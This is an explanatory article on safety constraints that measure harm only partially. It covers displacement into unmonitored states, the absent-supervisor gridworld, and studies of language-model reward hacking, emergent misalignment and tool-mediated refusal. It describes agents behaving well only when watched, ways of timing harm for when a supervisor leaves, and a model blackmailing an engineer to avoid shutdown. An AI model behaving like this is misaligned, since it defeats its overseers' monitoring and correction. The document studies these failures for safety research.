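# Safety constraints that measure only part of the harm, and harm that moves to where it is not measured

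## What a cost constraint measures and what it can miss

A safety constraint limits how much harm a system may cause while it pursues some other goal. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can, and a designer writes the limit as a budget on a second number, the cost. Road authorities, police forces and pollution regulators set similar limits for people and firms. All these limits depend on a person or instrument to count the harm, and the count usually covers only some of the situations in which harm can happen. An agent that optimizes under such a limit may do less harm, but it may also continue to do harm, or do more of it, in situations where harm isn't counted.

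### Budgets and multipliers

A reinforcement learning problem is usually modeled as a Markov decision process. At each step, the agent is in a state s (such as a robot's position and battery level), takes an action a, and receives a reward r(s,a). It then moves to a next state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A policy gives the probability of each available action in each state. The agent searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with a discount that makes later rewards count for less.

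A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, adds a cost function c(s,a) and a budget b. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit the framework to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. The problem reads:

maximize J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ b

Here π is the policy, J_r(π) is its expected total reward, and J_c(π) is its expected total cost. Because the limit applies to an expectation, a policy can meet a budget of 1 even if an occasional run costs 4, as long as enough other runs cost less than 1.

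A budget states the safety requirement directly, which is an advantage over subtracting a penalty from the reward. Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the designer has to guess the size of the penalty, because no formula converts the desired level of safety into the right size before training. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing.

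The usual algorithms still use a price, but they adjust it as they go. The price is the multiplier, λ. For a given λ the agent maximizes r(s,a) − λ·c(s,a), which is an ordinary problem without constraints. After each round the algorithm compares the cost with the budget and updates:

λ ← max(0, λ + α·(J_c(π) − b))

where α is a small step size. Overspending raises the price and underspending lowers it. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that nothing is lost by working with prices: at the best λ the priced problem has the same value as the constrained one, so long as rewards are bounded and some policy meets the limits with room to spare. Their proof works with the best achievable reward as a function of the limit. The slope of that function is what λ measures, namely how much extra reward one more unit of budget would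 buy.

### True harm, recorded cost and coverage

Everything so far assumes that the cost c in the constraint is the harm the designer cares about. To discuss cases where it isn't, it helps to split the cost in two. The notation is specific to this reference.

Let c(s,a) be the true harm of taking action a in state s, whether or not anything records it. Let d(s,a), a number between 0 and 1, be the coverage: the probability that harm done there gets into the record. The recorded cost is the product d(s,a)·c(s,a), and this product is what the constraint limits. If x(s,a) is the share of time that a policy spends on each pair of state and action, the constraint says

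Σ x(s,a)·d(s,a)·c(s,a) ≤ b

while the harm that escapes the record is

Σ x(s,a)·(1 − d(s,a))·c(s,a)

Nothing in the problem bounds the second sum. The agent's policy determines x, so optimization can shift time toward pairs where d is small. An uncovered state is one where harm is possible and coverage is zero or near zero.

Coverage can fail in several ways, and they often overlap:

- There is no supervisor. The penalty applies only while a person or a program is watching, as in the absent-supervisor gridworld, a toy test environment.
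- The agent can affect the sensor. The cost comes from a reading, and some actions change the reading without changing the harm.
- The list of hazards is incomplete. The designer wrote down the harms she thought of, and the others cost nothing.
- The cost depends on a hidden state. In a simulation in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026), the 49 cells of a grid produce only five different observations, so the agent can't generally tell which cell it occupies. Hogewind, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation*, trained agents that face a similar problem with images. In both cases the training signal still charges the true cost, so it's the agent's knowledge that is partial and not the coverage. Coverage fails once whatever computes the cost has the same restricted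 view.
- Some places or times have no monitor. A speed camera measures speed at the camera, and the rest of the road is a different matter.

Critics of constrained learning have pressed hardest on the problem that a cost function can leave out some harms. Ray and colleagues report the complaint that a cost function is one more thing to get wrong, so that constraints are "simply moving the alignment problem around instead of solving it". They reply that designers can learn cost functions from human data, as they do reward functions, and that a rule such as not striking people should carry over from task to task better than a reward does. They acknowledge that the second claim is a conjecture. A learned cost can also have gaps wherever its training data lacked the relevant cases, and optimization tends to make such gaps harmful. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell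 (2021) prove that, in a model with scarce resources, an optimizer that settles on a final state drives every valued attribute missing from its objective to its minimum.

In a small world, a cost can measure all of the harm. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, simulated a cleaning robot on a five-by-five grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. The robot can carry dirt to the bin or put a rug over it, and a sensor counts a covered cell as clean. A robot trained only on the sensor reading laid two rugs, delivered no dirt, and finished with a reading of 23 out of 24. Osei then assigned one unit of cost to each rug and one to any dirt the robot still held when the episode ended, and proved that in this world the gain in the sensor reading equals the number of deliveries plus the cost. The cost therefore measures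 exactly the gap between the sensor's reading and the real cleaning.

After training with a fixed multiplier of 2, the robot laid no rugs and delivered two of the four patches. It still incurred one unit of cost, which by Osei's definitions means it picked up one patch and never delivered it, so "eliminates the gaming" slightly overstates the result. The reported totals are also inconsistent, since both robots finish at 23 on a grid that should start at 20, yet their gains are listed as 2 and 3. The experiment covers only one layout and comes from a single-author preprint. I would give more weight to the proof, which was possible because Osei built the world and could list every way for dirt to leave a cell. Designers outside a gridworld usually can't do that.

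### An example with three routes

A delivery robot can reach its destination by three routes. Route A crosses a busy warehouse floor where sensors log every near-collision. Route B runs through a crowded corridor with no sensors, and route C is longer but has no people along it. The recorded cost may average at most 1 per trip.

| Route | Reward | True harm | Recorded cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 4 |
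| B | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Without a constraint, the robot always takes A, for a reward of 10 and a true harm of 4. The sensors log all of that harm, so an audit at this stage, based on where the robot goes, would show 100% coverage.

The constraint limits the average recorded cost to 1 per trip. A has a recorded cost of 4, so the robot can take it on at most 25% of trips. It takes B on the other 75%, because B and C both have a recorded cost of zero and B has the higher reward. The average reward is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 9 = 9.25, the recorded cost is 1, and the true harm is 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 6 = 5.5. The robot meets its limit but does more harm than it did without the constraint. The same audit would now find that the record includes 1 of the 5.5 units of harm, or about 18%.

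With a multiplier of λ, the penalized rewards are 10 − 4λ for route A, 9 for B and 6 for C. When λ is below 0.25, A is best, so the robot exceeds the cost limit and λ rises. When λ is above 0.25, B is best, so the recorded cost is zero and λ falls. So λ settles around 0.25, where A and B tie.

When A and B tie, every mix of them has the same penalized value, so the multiplier alone doesn't fix the 25/75 split. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog essay, makes the general point that even at the optimal multiplier, the penalized problem has many solutions that don't solve the original one. Here the update rule produces the split. With a step size of 0.01, a round on A raises λ by 0.03 and a round on B lowers it by 0.01, so three rounds on B offset each round on A. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*,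 prove that such switching meets the limits in the long run and comes close to the best reward, although no single policy needs to be optimal.

With full coverage, the recorded cost of B is 6, so its priced reward is 9 − 6λ, which is below A's 10 − 4λ at every price. That leaves A and C, whose priced rewards are equal when 10 − 4λ = 6, at λ = 1. The robot takes A on 25% of trips and C on 75%, for an average reward of 7 and an average true harm of 1.

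| Case | Choice | Reward | Recorded cost | True harm | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | A | 10 | 4 | 4 | none |
| Constraint, B uncovered | A 25%, B 75% | 9.25 | 1 | 5.5 | 0.25 |
| Constraint, full coverage | A 25%, C 75% | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Incomplete coverage makes safety appear to require giving up less reward than it does. The robot gives up 0.75 of reward, where a limit covering all the harm would make it give up 3, and the multiplier is a quarter of what it should be. Kushwaha and colleagues read a high multiplier as a sign that the agent gives up a lot of reward for safety, which is right as far as recorded cost goes. But a low multiplier doesn't necessarily mean that safety and the task hardly conflict. In this example, it is low only because the constraint doesn't cover the corridor.

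Tightening the budget increases the true harm, which is 6 − b/2 for any budget b between 0 and 4 when B is uncovered. Each unit cut from the budget therefore adds half a unit of harm. Under an outright ban on recorded cost, which Kushwaha and colleagues would class as an instantaneous constraint, the robot goes through the corridor on every trip, and the harm is 6.

Monitoring a small part of the harm in the corridor is slightly worse than monitoring none of it, but monitoring more reduces the total harm. Suppose a monitor catches a fraction q of the harm there, so that B has a recorded cost of 6q. As q rises from 0 to one sixth, the true harm rises from 5.5 to 6, because B uses up some of the budget and leaves less for A, the less harmful action. Beyond one sixth, the robot mixes B with C, and the harm falls as 1/q, to 4 at q = 0.25 and 2 just below q = 0.5. Past one half, the robot stops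 using B and the harm is 1, the same as with full coverage.

### Uncovered harm and displacement

The 4.5 units of harm in the corridor (0.75 × 6) are uncovered harm, meaning harm that the record misses. They are also displacement, meaning a rise in uncovered harm that the constraint caused. Only displacement requires a comparison with what the robot did without the constraint. Without it, the robot never entered the corridor, so all 4.5 units count as displaced.

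If B's reward were 11 instead of 9, the robot would take B on every trip with or without a constraint. The recorded cost and the multiplier would both be 0, and the true harm would be 6, all of it uncovered and none of it displaced. When harm has been displaced, as it is when B's reward is 9, loosening the limit would bring some of it back to where the sensors are and, in this example, reduce the total. When the harm was never counted, loosening the limit changes nothing, and the only useful step is to extend the count to include it.

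Displacement doesn't always mean the constraint backfired, either. If the corridor's true harm were 2 instead of 6, the constrained robot would still move 75% of its trips there and displace 1.5 units of harm, but total harm would fall from 4 to 2.5. With this budget, the total rises only if the corridor is more harmful than the floor. Harm can also fall in places the intervention never targeted, which crime prevention researchers call a diffusion of benefits.

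All of these judgments need an estimate of what an unconstrained agent would have done. This is easy to get in simulation. Osei trained one robot with the cost and one without, and Ray and colleagues ran unconstrained algorithms as baselines on their benchmark to show that good task performance there doesn't automatically bring safety. The baseline is enough for these judgments only if someone also logs true harm in the states the cost doesn't cover, because the recorded cost alone makes the corridor look like the safest place in the building.

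Displacement in the example depends on three conditions. One is that an uncovered option exists, and the figures for q show that an option can count as uncovered here whenever q is below one half.

The option also has to offer more reward than the harmless alternative, C, but its reward need not be close to that of the covered option. Any reward for B between 6 and 10 gives the same 25/75 mix and the same 5.5 units of harm. Only the multiplier, (10 − reward of B)/4, changes. If the designer could raise the reward of C above that of B, the robot would leave the corridor even without a monitor.

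Finally, the agent has to be able to find the option. It can do this by trial and error, without knowing what a sensor is, because trips through B earn a good reward and no recorded cost. How soon it finds each option depends on how hard that option is to reach by chance. In Osei's grid, using a rug takes a single action, while an honest delivery takes a sequence (reach the dirt, pick it up, reach the bin, drop it) that random exploration seldom completes. Osei therefore mixed demonstrations of honest delivery into every training batch. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote those demonstrations, and the robot's real cleaning fell back toward the level of the robot trained without a cost.

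## A penalty that applies only while a supervisor is present

In the warehouse example, coverage depended on which route the robot took. It can also depend on whether a supervisor is watching, so the same action in the same place is penalized at one time and not at another. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small test of this case, and other researchers have since tested language models on it.

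### The gridworld suite

The test belongs to a suite of nine environments that DeepMind, an AI company, released as open-source code. Each environment is a grid of at most ten by ten cells, and the agent moves one cell at a time. In several environments, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal cell and loses 1 point for every step. An episode lasts at most 100 steps.

Every environment has two scoring functions. The agent trains on the observed reward and never sees the performance function, which scores what the designers wanted. In four of the grids the two functions agree. Leike and colleagues call these robustness problems: the agent has the right reward but may have trouble earning it, for instance after a lava field has shifted by one cell between training and test. In the other five, the specification problems, the functions differ, as they would if a designer had left something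 out of the reward. In one of these the agent can push a box into a corner and can't get it out again, and in another it can make dry tomato plants look watered.

Ordinary training pushes an agent toward robustness because a more robust agent earns more reward. But if the reward itself is faulty, the agent has no incentive to correct the fault.

One of the robustness grids, an island surrounded by water, has an explicit safety constraint. At every step the agent receives its distance from the water, which it should keep above zero even while learning. The two algorithms that Leike and colleagues tested could not use this distance, and both stepped into the water more than 100 times before learning the way to the goal.

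### The absent-supervisor grid

In the absent-supervisor grid, a yellow tile lies on the shorter route to the goal. At the start of each episode, a fair coin flip decides whether a supervisor is present for the whole episode. The agent loses 30 points of reward for stepping on the tile if the supervisor is present, and nothing otherwise. The performance function subtracts the 30 in both cases, so the designers want the agent to take the longer route every time.

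The agent can tell whether a supervisor is present, because the grid looks different and a separate signal also indicates it. Leike and colleagues made supervision visible on purpose. A test usually differs noticeably from real use, and a capable system could learn to behave well only in the test, much as some diesel cars cut their emissions only when they detected that they were being measured.

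In the notation of the previous section, crossing the tile does a true harm of 30. Its coverage is 1 in supervised episodes and 0 in the rest. The short way takes three steps and the long way nine, which gives the returns that Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, lists for this grid: 47 for the shortcut without a punishment, 17 for the shortcut with one, and 41 for the long way. Three policies are worth comparing, with averages over supervised and unsupervised episodes:

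| Policy | Observed return | Hidden performance | Episodes with a crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the long way | 41 | 41 | none |
| Long way if watched, shortcut if not | 44 | 29 | half |
| Always the shortcut | 32 | 17 | all |

The middle policy earns the most observed reward, and both of the algorithms that Leike and colleagues trained learned it. A2C adjusts its policy using experience gathered with that policy, while Rainbow estimates how much each action is worth and learns from a store of past moves. Each ran for a million steps on a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, which was small even for 2017. The researchers trained 20 copies from different random seeds and dropped the worst quarter, because A2C sometimes collapsed during training. Dropping those runs makes the algorithms look more reliable than they were, but it hardly weakens the finding, because an agent has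 to learn its reward well to cheat here. *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments* (Leike, Krakovna and Orseau, 2017), DeepMind's announcement of the suite, describes the agents' failures as unsurprising, because nobody had designed the agents for these problems.

Replacing the fixed punishment with a budget would not have helped. Suppose the designer allows only a small number of recorded crossings and uses a multiplier to enforce the limit. The multiplier rises until a supervised crossing has no advantage, where 47 − λ = 41, so it settles at 6. Unsupervised crossings remain unpenalized. The multiplier would also settle at 6 with full coverage, so a designer could not tell from its value that half the episodes go unrecorded. In the warehouse, by contrast, the missing sensors lowered the multiplier to a quarter of its proper value.

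### When the shortcut pays

Suppose the agent can't tell whether anyone is watching, and let p be the chance of a punishment. The shortcut then returns 47 − 30p on average, and the long way still returns 41. The long way is better when

47 − 30p < 41, that is, when p > 0.2

More generally, to deter the shortcut, the chance of punishment has to exceed the gain from the shortcut divided by the size of the punishment, here 6/30. A supervisor who is present half the time is well above that threshold, so A2C and Rainbow took the shortcut because they could see when the supervisor was absent, not because supervision was too rare.

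An imperfect cue about the supervisor's presence is enough to restore the incentive. Suppose the cue is right with probability a. When it indicates that nobody is there, the chance of being watched is 1 − a, which falls below 0.2 once a exceeds 0.8. The agent then does best by crossing whenever the cue indicates that nobody is there. With a less reliable cue, it does best by going the long way in every episode.

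Leike and colleagues suggest randomized inspections, modelled on the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which every inmate constantly feels watched. In this grid, an inspector who turns up unpredictably in 21% of episodes makes the long way the better choice in every episode, while a visible supervisor who is present in half of episodes deters the agent only in those.

Inspecting only 21% of the time leaves almost no room for error, though. A cue that is right 52% of the time is enough to make the shortcut the better choice when it suggests no inspector is coming. Even without a cue, the agent may struggle to learn that the shortcut is worse. The shortcut averages 40.7, against 41 for avoiding it, and that gap of 0.3 is hard to detect when returns differ by 30 depending on whether the inspector came. More frequent inspections or a larger punishment would help with both problems.

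Their other suggestion leaves the supervisor as she is and adds a penalty to the agent's training loss. The penalty grows with the mutual information between the agent's actions and the supervisor's presence, which measures, in bits, how much you can learn about one from the other. If an agent cheats only when unwatched, you can always tell from its route whether the supervisor was there, which is one bit of information per episode. If it takes the same route every time, you learn nothing about her presence from the route.

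With a penalty of β per bit, the cheating policy is worth 44 − β and the long way is worth 41, so always taking the long way is better than the cheating policy when β is above 3. The agent could still cheat occasionally, which reveals less information and so incurs a smaller penalty. If the choice of route is treated as a single action, β has to be a little over 6 to make occasional cheating worse than always taking the long way.

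A penalty on mutual information only makes watched and unwatched behaviour alike, however, and the agent can achieve that by behaving badly in both cases. If the supervisor came in only 10% of episodes, always taking the shortcut would return 47 − 3 = 44 on average, and always taking the long way would return 41. A large penalty would then lead the agent to take the shortcut in every episode instead of 90% of them. The remedy therefore depends on the same threshold as inspection, since supervision has to be frequent enough, or the punishment large enough, for the long way to return more on average. Leike and colleagues suggested both ideas but tested neither.

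### Half the harm, and none of it displaced

The partial penalty reduces harm in this grid. With no penalty, an agent would take the shortcut in every episode and do 30 units of harm each time. With a penalty only in supervised episodes, it takes the shortcut only in the unsupervised half, for an average of 15 units per episode. The penalty doesn't cover this remaining harm, but it didn't displace it either, because the agent would have taken the shortcut in the unsupervised episodes anyway.

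Displacement is impossible in this grid because the coin toss settles the supervisor's presence for the whole episode, and the agent can't move its crossing from a supervised episode to an unsupervised one. It would become possible with a small change, in which a supervisor who is present at the start leaves after a few steps and the agent can wait, for example by walking into a wall. Each step of waiting lowers the return by 1, so waiting w steps and then taking the shortcut returns 47 − w. That is more than the long way returns whenever w is less than 6.

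If the supervisor leaves early enough, the agent crosses in every episode and the harm is back to 30, the same as with no penalty. Without the penalty, the agent would have crossed in front of her in half of the episodes. Now it waits until she has left, which moves 15 units of harm from covered to uncovered states. The harm would exceed 30 if a crossing did more damage with nobody there to step in. If the supervisor instead leaves at random, with probability h at each step, the expected wait is 1/h steps, and waiting is better for the agent than the detour when h is above one sixth. She can prevent the waiting by staying for at least six steps, since it is then no better for the agent than the detour.

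An agent that can act directly on the supervisor has another way to move harm to where it is not measured. Leike and colleagues mention an earlier toy problem by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, in which the supervisor sees only part of the grid and the agent can block that view.

### Language models on the same grid

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the suite to text. A language model receives the grid as characters, reasons in writing and picks one of the four moves. They tested four models from 2025, over 100 episodes from 5 random seeds, with at most 50 steps per episode and the last four steps in view. In the absent-supervisor grid the models scored as follows:

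| Model | Observed | Hidden | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 14.81 | 0.41 | 14.40 |
| GPT-5-mini | 28.09 | 13.39 | 14.70 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 22.49 | 5.39 | 17.10 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25.80 | 12.30 | 13.50 |

Çağatan and Zhao present these gaps as evidence of specification gaming, meaning that a model collects the reward while defeating the reward's purpose. The gap can't show that here, because any agent that crosses the tile once in each unsupervised episode has a gap of about 15 (30 times one half), whether it cheats when unwatched or ignores the supervisor.

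The observed score can distinguish skilful cheating, which earns about 44, from always taking the shortcut, which earns at most 32. All four models scored below 32. Çağatan and Zhao also report that the models took the short path whether or not the supervisor was there. When the supervisor was there, they incurred a punishment of 30 in plain view, which no reward-seeking agent would do if it knew about the punishment. In another grid, the researchers found a model that scored well on safety by accident, because it mistook the tile that shuts it down for an item to collect. The low hidden scores on the absent-supervisor grid also look accidental.

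They then used reinforcement learning to train four smaller models, versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The algorithm samples several attempts from the same starting point and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Before training, the models wandered until time ran out or did worse, with average scores between −47 and −63 on both measures. Training raised the observed reward sharply at all sizes. In the two smallest models, the hidden score stayed near zero, far below the observed one. Two of three runs at 7 billion parameters reached about 25 observed and 10 hidden, while the third stalled. At 14 billion, the scores were about 40 and 25, but the budget ran out before training fully converged.

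Those last figures are the most informative because an agent that always takes the shortcut can't average 40. The largest model must therefore have avoided the tile in most supervised episodes and crossed it in the unsupervised ones, as A2C and Rainbow did. The gap is about 15 at both of the larger sizes. The hidden score is higher at 14 billion because the model does harm in only half of the episodes, but that score is still 16 below what the long way would earn.

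Çağatan and Zhao blame the failures on exploration: a competent model sees the goal, heads straight for it, and never tries the safe path. They tried four remedies:

- an algorithm that gives credit to single steps instead of whole episodes
- a prompt that encouraged the model to visit unexplored cells and question the obvious move
- a history of ten past steps in place of two
- a bonus for randomness in the model's output

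None of the interventions removed the shortcut. The exploration prompt delayed it. The randomness bonus made no difference at its original strength, and at ten times that strength it made the output incoherent.

Poor exploration may explain why the smaller models ignored the supervisor, but it can't explain the gap between observed and hidden reward. The policy with the highest observed reward in this grid takes the shortcut in every unsupervised episode, so a model that explored perfectly would end at 44 observed and 29 hidden. The four remedies don't address this because they can only help a model find more of the observed reward, which is itself flawed.

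### Whether the test is fair

The prompts give the model its symbol on the grid, the available moves, the current observation and recent steps. They leave out the goal, the rewards and the purpose of the yellow tile. A model with no training on the grid cannot know that the tile does harm, so its low score may reflect this ignorance.

Çağatan and Zhao withhold the description so that the models can't recognize a published test and recite the safe answer, and because nobody can list every safe behaviour in advance for a real task. They also tested a different grid, a boat race where the agent should complete laps but can collect reward by going back and forth over one tile. When they told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 48.42 without that instruction, and they conclude that the missing description isn't the main cause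 of the gap.

The check doesn't support that strong a conclusion. A single sentence about the goal closed more than half the gap between the two models, and the rest could be a difference in ability. The boat race also differs from the absent-supervisor grid, where nobody can tell from the layout that an unmarked tile is forbidden. The objection seems right for the untrained models.

The complaint that agents are judged on a score they can't see has less force for trained agents. Leike and colleagues expected this complaint about their original agents and answered that they had hidden the score deliberately, because designers will sometimes write down the wrong reward and want agents that follow its spirit anyway. A trained agent in the absent-supervisor grid has some evidence of what the designers want, because the penalty applied in half of its episodes. It could infer that they want the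 same thing when the supervisor is away. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't make that inference. It treats supervised and unsupervised crossings as separate situations with separate returns, and it learns both returns correctly.

### Adding a signal, or removing one

Gallego adds a warning for the crossings that the penalty misses. In his method, a language model with fixed weights plans a whole route and then receives one bit per step, a warning if the step was dangerous. After every three episodes, it writes itself a new list of rules. In the absent-supervisor grid, the warning comes whenever the hidden score falls below the observed one. That happens only when the model crosses without a supervisor, because a supervised crossing loses 30 on both scores.

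After three rounds, all three runs with Gemini 3 Flash took the long way and scored 41. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did less well. In Gallego's results table, its median hidden score over three runs is 25 and its range is 17 to 41, so only one run can have settled on the long way. Gallego also reports 41 for it in his text, but in the table that is only its highest score.

The median number of warnings for Claude was nevertheless zero. A run with a score of 25 could consist of two punished crossings and one trip by the long way, none of which sets off a warning. Gallego's stated aim for his method is the most reward with no warnings, and a model can meet that limit while still crossing the tile in front of the supervisor. Here the observed reward at least reflects those crossings.

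False alarms hurt performance on this grid more than on any of the other four in Gallego's experiment. When at least 20% of harmless steps produced a spurious warning, Claude's hidden score fell to 17, the score for always taking the shortcut. Gallego didn't test missed warnings, which he expects to be worse, and warnings are missed when the supervisor is absent. To warn the model about an unsupervised crossing, a person or program has to observe it, and then the episode is no longer unsupervised. He argues that a judge who only has to flag a dangerous step has an easier job than a designer who has to write the rule. That may well be true, but the judge still has to observe the step.

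He also built an office version, in which a model reviews documents and can skim three at once, with an auditor present half the time. It is a weaker test than the grid because the model gains nothing by cheating. Even with the auditor away, honest review returns 39 and skimming returns 27. Models that reflected on the observed reward alone also learned to review honestly.

In *PARENTING*, Frye and Feige (2019) instead let the agent learn nothing from unsupervised steps. The agent gets no reward for the task. In unfamiliar surroundings, it asks a human, the parent, to choose between two actions. At other times, it shows the parent pairs of short recordings of its own behaviour and asks which is better. It then trains its policy to predict the parent's choices, so it has nothing to learn from when nobody is watching. In the original grid, by contrast, an unsupervised crossing teaches the agent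 that the shortcut is worth 47.

Frye and Feige reduced the punishment to 10, so crossing the tile gives a higher average return whenever the chance of punishment is below 6/10. An ordinary reward learner that was watched half the time would therefore cross even if it couldn't see the supervisor, for an average return of 42. They trained their agent with 50 questions to the parent, always with the supervisor present, and then removed the supervisor. In 100 trials the agent's preferred policy never crossed the tile. It stayed optimal in 96, and in the other 4 the change in the grid's appearance sent the agent into a wall.

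Those four trials show the remaining kind of error. The agent no longer has an incentive to exploit the supervisor's absence, but it has to apply what it learned under supervision to a situation that looks different. Frye and Feige describe this as distributional shift, as when the lava moves between training and test, and they expect the policy to carry over as long as the absence doesn't change the surroundings in an important way. In their grid it changed only the coloured bars at the sides. They also simulated the parent with a program that gave perfect answers, and for this experiment they changed one setting to make the agent rely less on the cells next to it.

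The distinction between a missing signal and a signal of zero doesn't require a parent, and later work on monitored decision processes builds it into the reward.

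## Safety training that covers chat but not agentic tasks

The developer of a language model can also penalize harm in some situations and not in others. After pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large collection, the developer trains it further to shape how it behaves. For safety, the developer typically has people or a second model score the model's replies to a set of prompts, many of them harmful requests. Harmful replies get low scores, which penalizes harm only on the prompts in the set. If the set consists of conversations, it leaves out agentic tasks, in which the model works over many steps and acts through tools, such as programs that send email, run code or move money.

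In the notation of the first section, coverage is then close to 1 on chat prompts and 0 on agentic ones. An agent that learned a separate value for every situation would learn nothing about agentic tasks from a penalty in chat. But a language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on chat can also improve or worsen its agentic behaviour.

### Models that learned to cheat on coding tests

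In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found such a gap. They told a model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning in coding environments that Anthropic used for its Claude models. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a small public setup of this type, with 103 coding problems whose tests are wrong. A model can pass by ending the program before the tests run or by writing the expected outputs into the code.

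The model in the Anthropic study learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, including trying to sabotage code. Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment. After ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts, the model behaved well on chat-like tests but still misbehaved on agentic tasks.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found a sharp split of this kind in OpenAI's GPT-4o. They fine-tuned the model on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful chat, then asked it open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly, with and without a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) that asked for the answer as a Python string. The model trained on 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with the coding prompt and less than 0.4% of the time without it. For the model trained on 90%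 insecure code, the figures were 25.0% and less than 0.4%. Raising the share of chat from 10% to 80% therefore barely reduced misalignment under the coding prompt, and a standard test without that prompt would have found almost no misalignment in either model.

These questions aren't agentic tasks, since the model only writes an answer. But a few words of formatting brought out behaviour that the standard questions didn't.

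### Whether the harm moved or stayed

There are several ways a model could end up behaving well in chat but badly with tools. The rates below are invented and give harmful responses per 100 tasks.

| Case | Chat | Agentic |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 40 | 30 |
| After, harm stayed | 2 | 30 |
| After, harm was displaced | 2 | 40 |
| After, benefits spread | 2 | 15 |

All three models would show a gap between chat and agentic behaviour if a researcher tested them only after training. To tell them apart, the researcher also needs the agentic rate of the same model without the chat training, which is 30 (the last number in the first row). The chat training has displaced harm into agentic tasks only if the agentic rate after training is higher than that.

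MacDiarmid and colleagues describe misbehaviour that came from the coding environments and stayed in agentic tasks after the chat training failed to remove it.

Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on increasing amounts of chat. The more chat examples they used, the less often the model gave misaligned answers under the coding prompt. After 10,000 chat examples, 0.41% of answers under that prompt were still misaligned, by their estimate ten times the rate without it.

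Their experiments with mixed training sets produced one exception. On average, the rate of misaligned answers under the coding prompt rose with the share of insecure code, but on some questions it peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. On those questions, over part of the range, adding chat data went with worse behaviour under the coding prompt, and the difference was larger than the variation between training runs. This is the closest these experiments come to showing displacement, and it appears only on individual questions.

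The second case involves Anthropic's production models, and here nobody was trying to make the model misbehave. In one fictional test, a model with access to a company's email learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in up to 96% of runs. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, report that almost all of the safety data for the Claude 4 models was chat without tool use.

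The researchers considered whether the safety training had encouraged the blackmail, whether other training had, or whether the behaviour came from pretraining and the safety training had failed to correct it. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account, describes a relevant experiment in which the researchers ran a scaled-down version of the safety training on a smaller model and tracked its rate of agentic misbehaviour throughout. The rate fell slightly and soon levelled off. If the training had moved harm into agentic tasks, the rate should have risen.

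That is decent evidence that the harm remained, though it comes from one small model and a reduced pipeline. The longer account gives further evidence. In a variant of the tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think that the model treats such a scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and reverts to behaving like the AIs in the fiction it was pretrained on.

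Displacement also has less room to occur here than in the warehouse, because users, not the model, choose whether it gets a chat prompt or an agentic task. A user whose request is refused in chat could give the same request to an agent, and the harm would then move without any change in the model. Displacement could also happen within a single response if training scored only the text, since a model can refuse in words and still make the tool call. None of these studies measured either route.

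### Refusals in chat and with tools

In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026), Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues gave eight open models harmful requests from AgentHarm, a benchmark that supplies matching tools for each request. The models refused between 73% and nearly 100% of the requests in plain conversation, but only 10% to 79% of the same requests when they had the tools and were told to use them. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate fell from 94% to 10%, while Gemma-4-12B's fell only from 94% to 78%.

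Rodríguez and colleagues also changed the prompt one step at a time to find where the drop in refusals began. A system prompt that described the model as an agent, with no tools attached, made little difference. Adding the tool definitions lowered refusal in all eight models, by 6 to 39 points, even though the prompt told the model to reply in conversation. With tools present, the researchers could still tell from the models' internal activations whether a request was harmful, but it took a stronger signal of harm to produce a refusal.

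Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, followed individual requests from one setting to the other. They wrote 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, each in a chat version and a version that named particular tools. Fixed rules flagged unsafe calls, for instance a wire transfer with no approval on file. Of the requests that a model refused in chat, the share that led to an unsafe call was:

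| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after a chat refusal | Unsafe call otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

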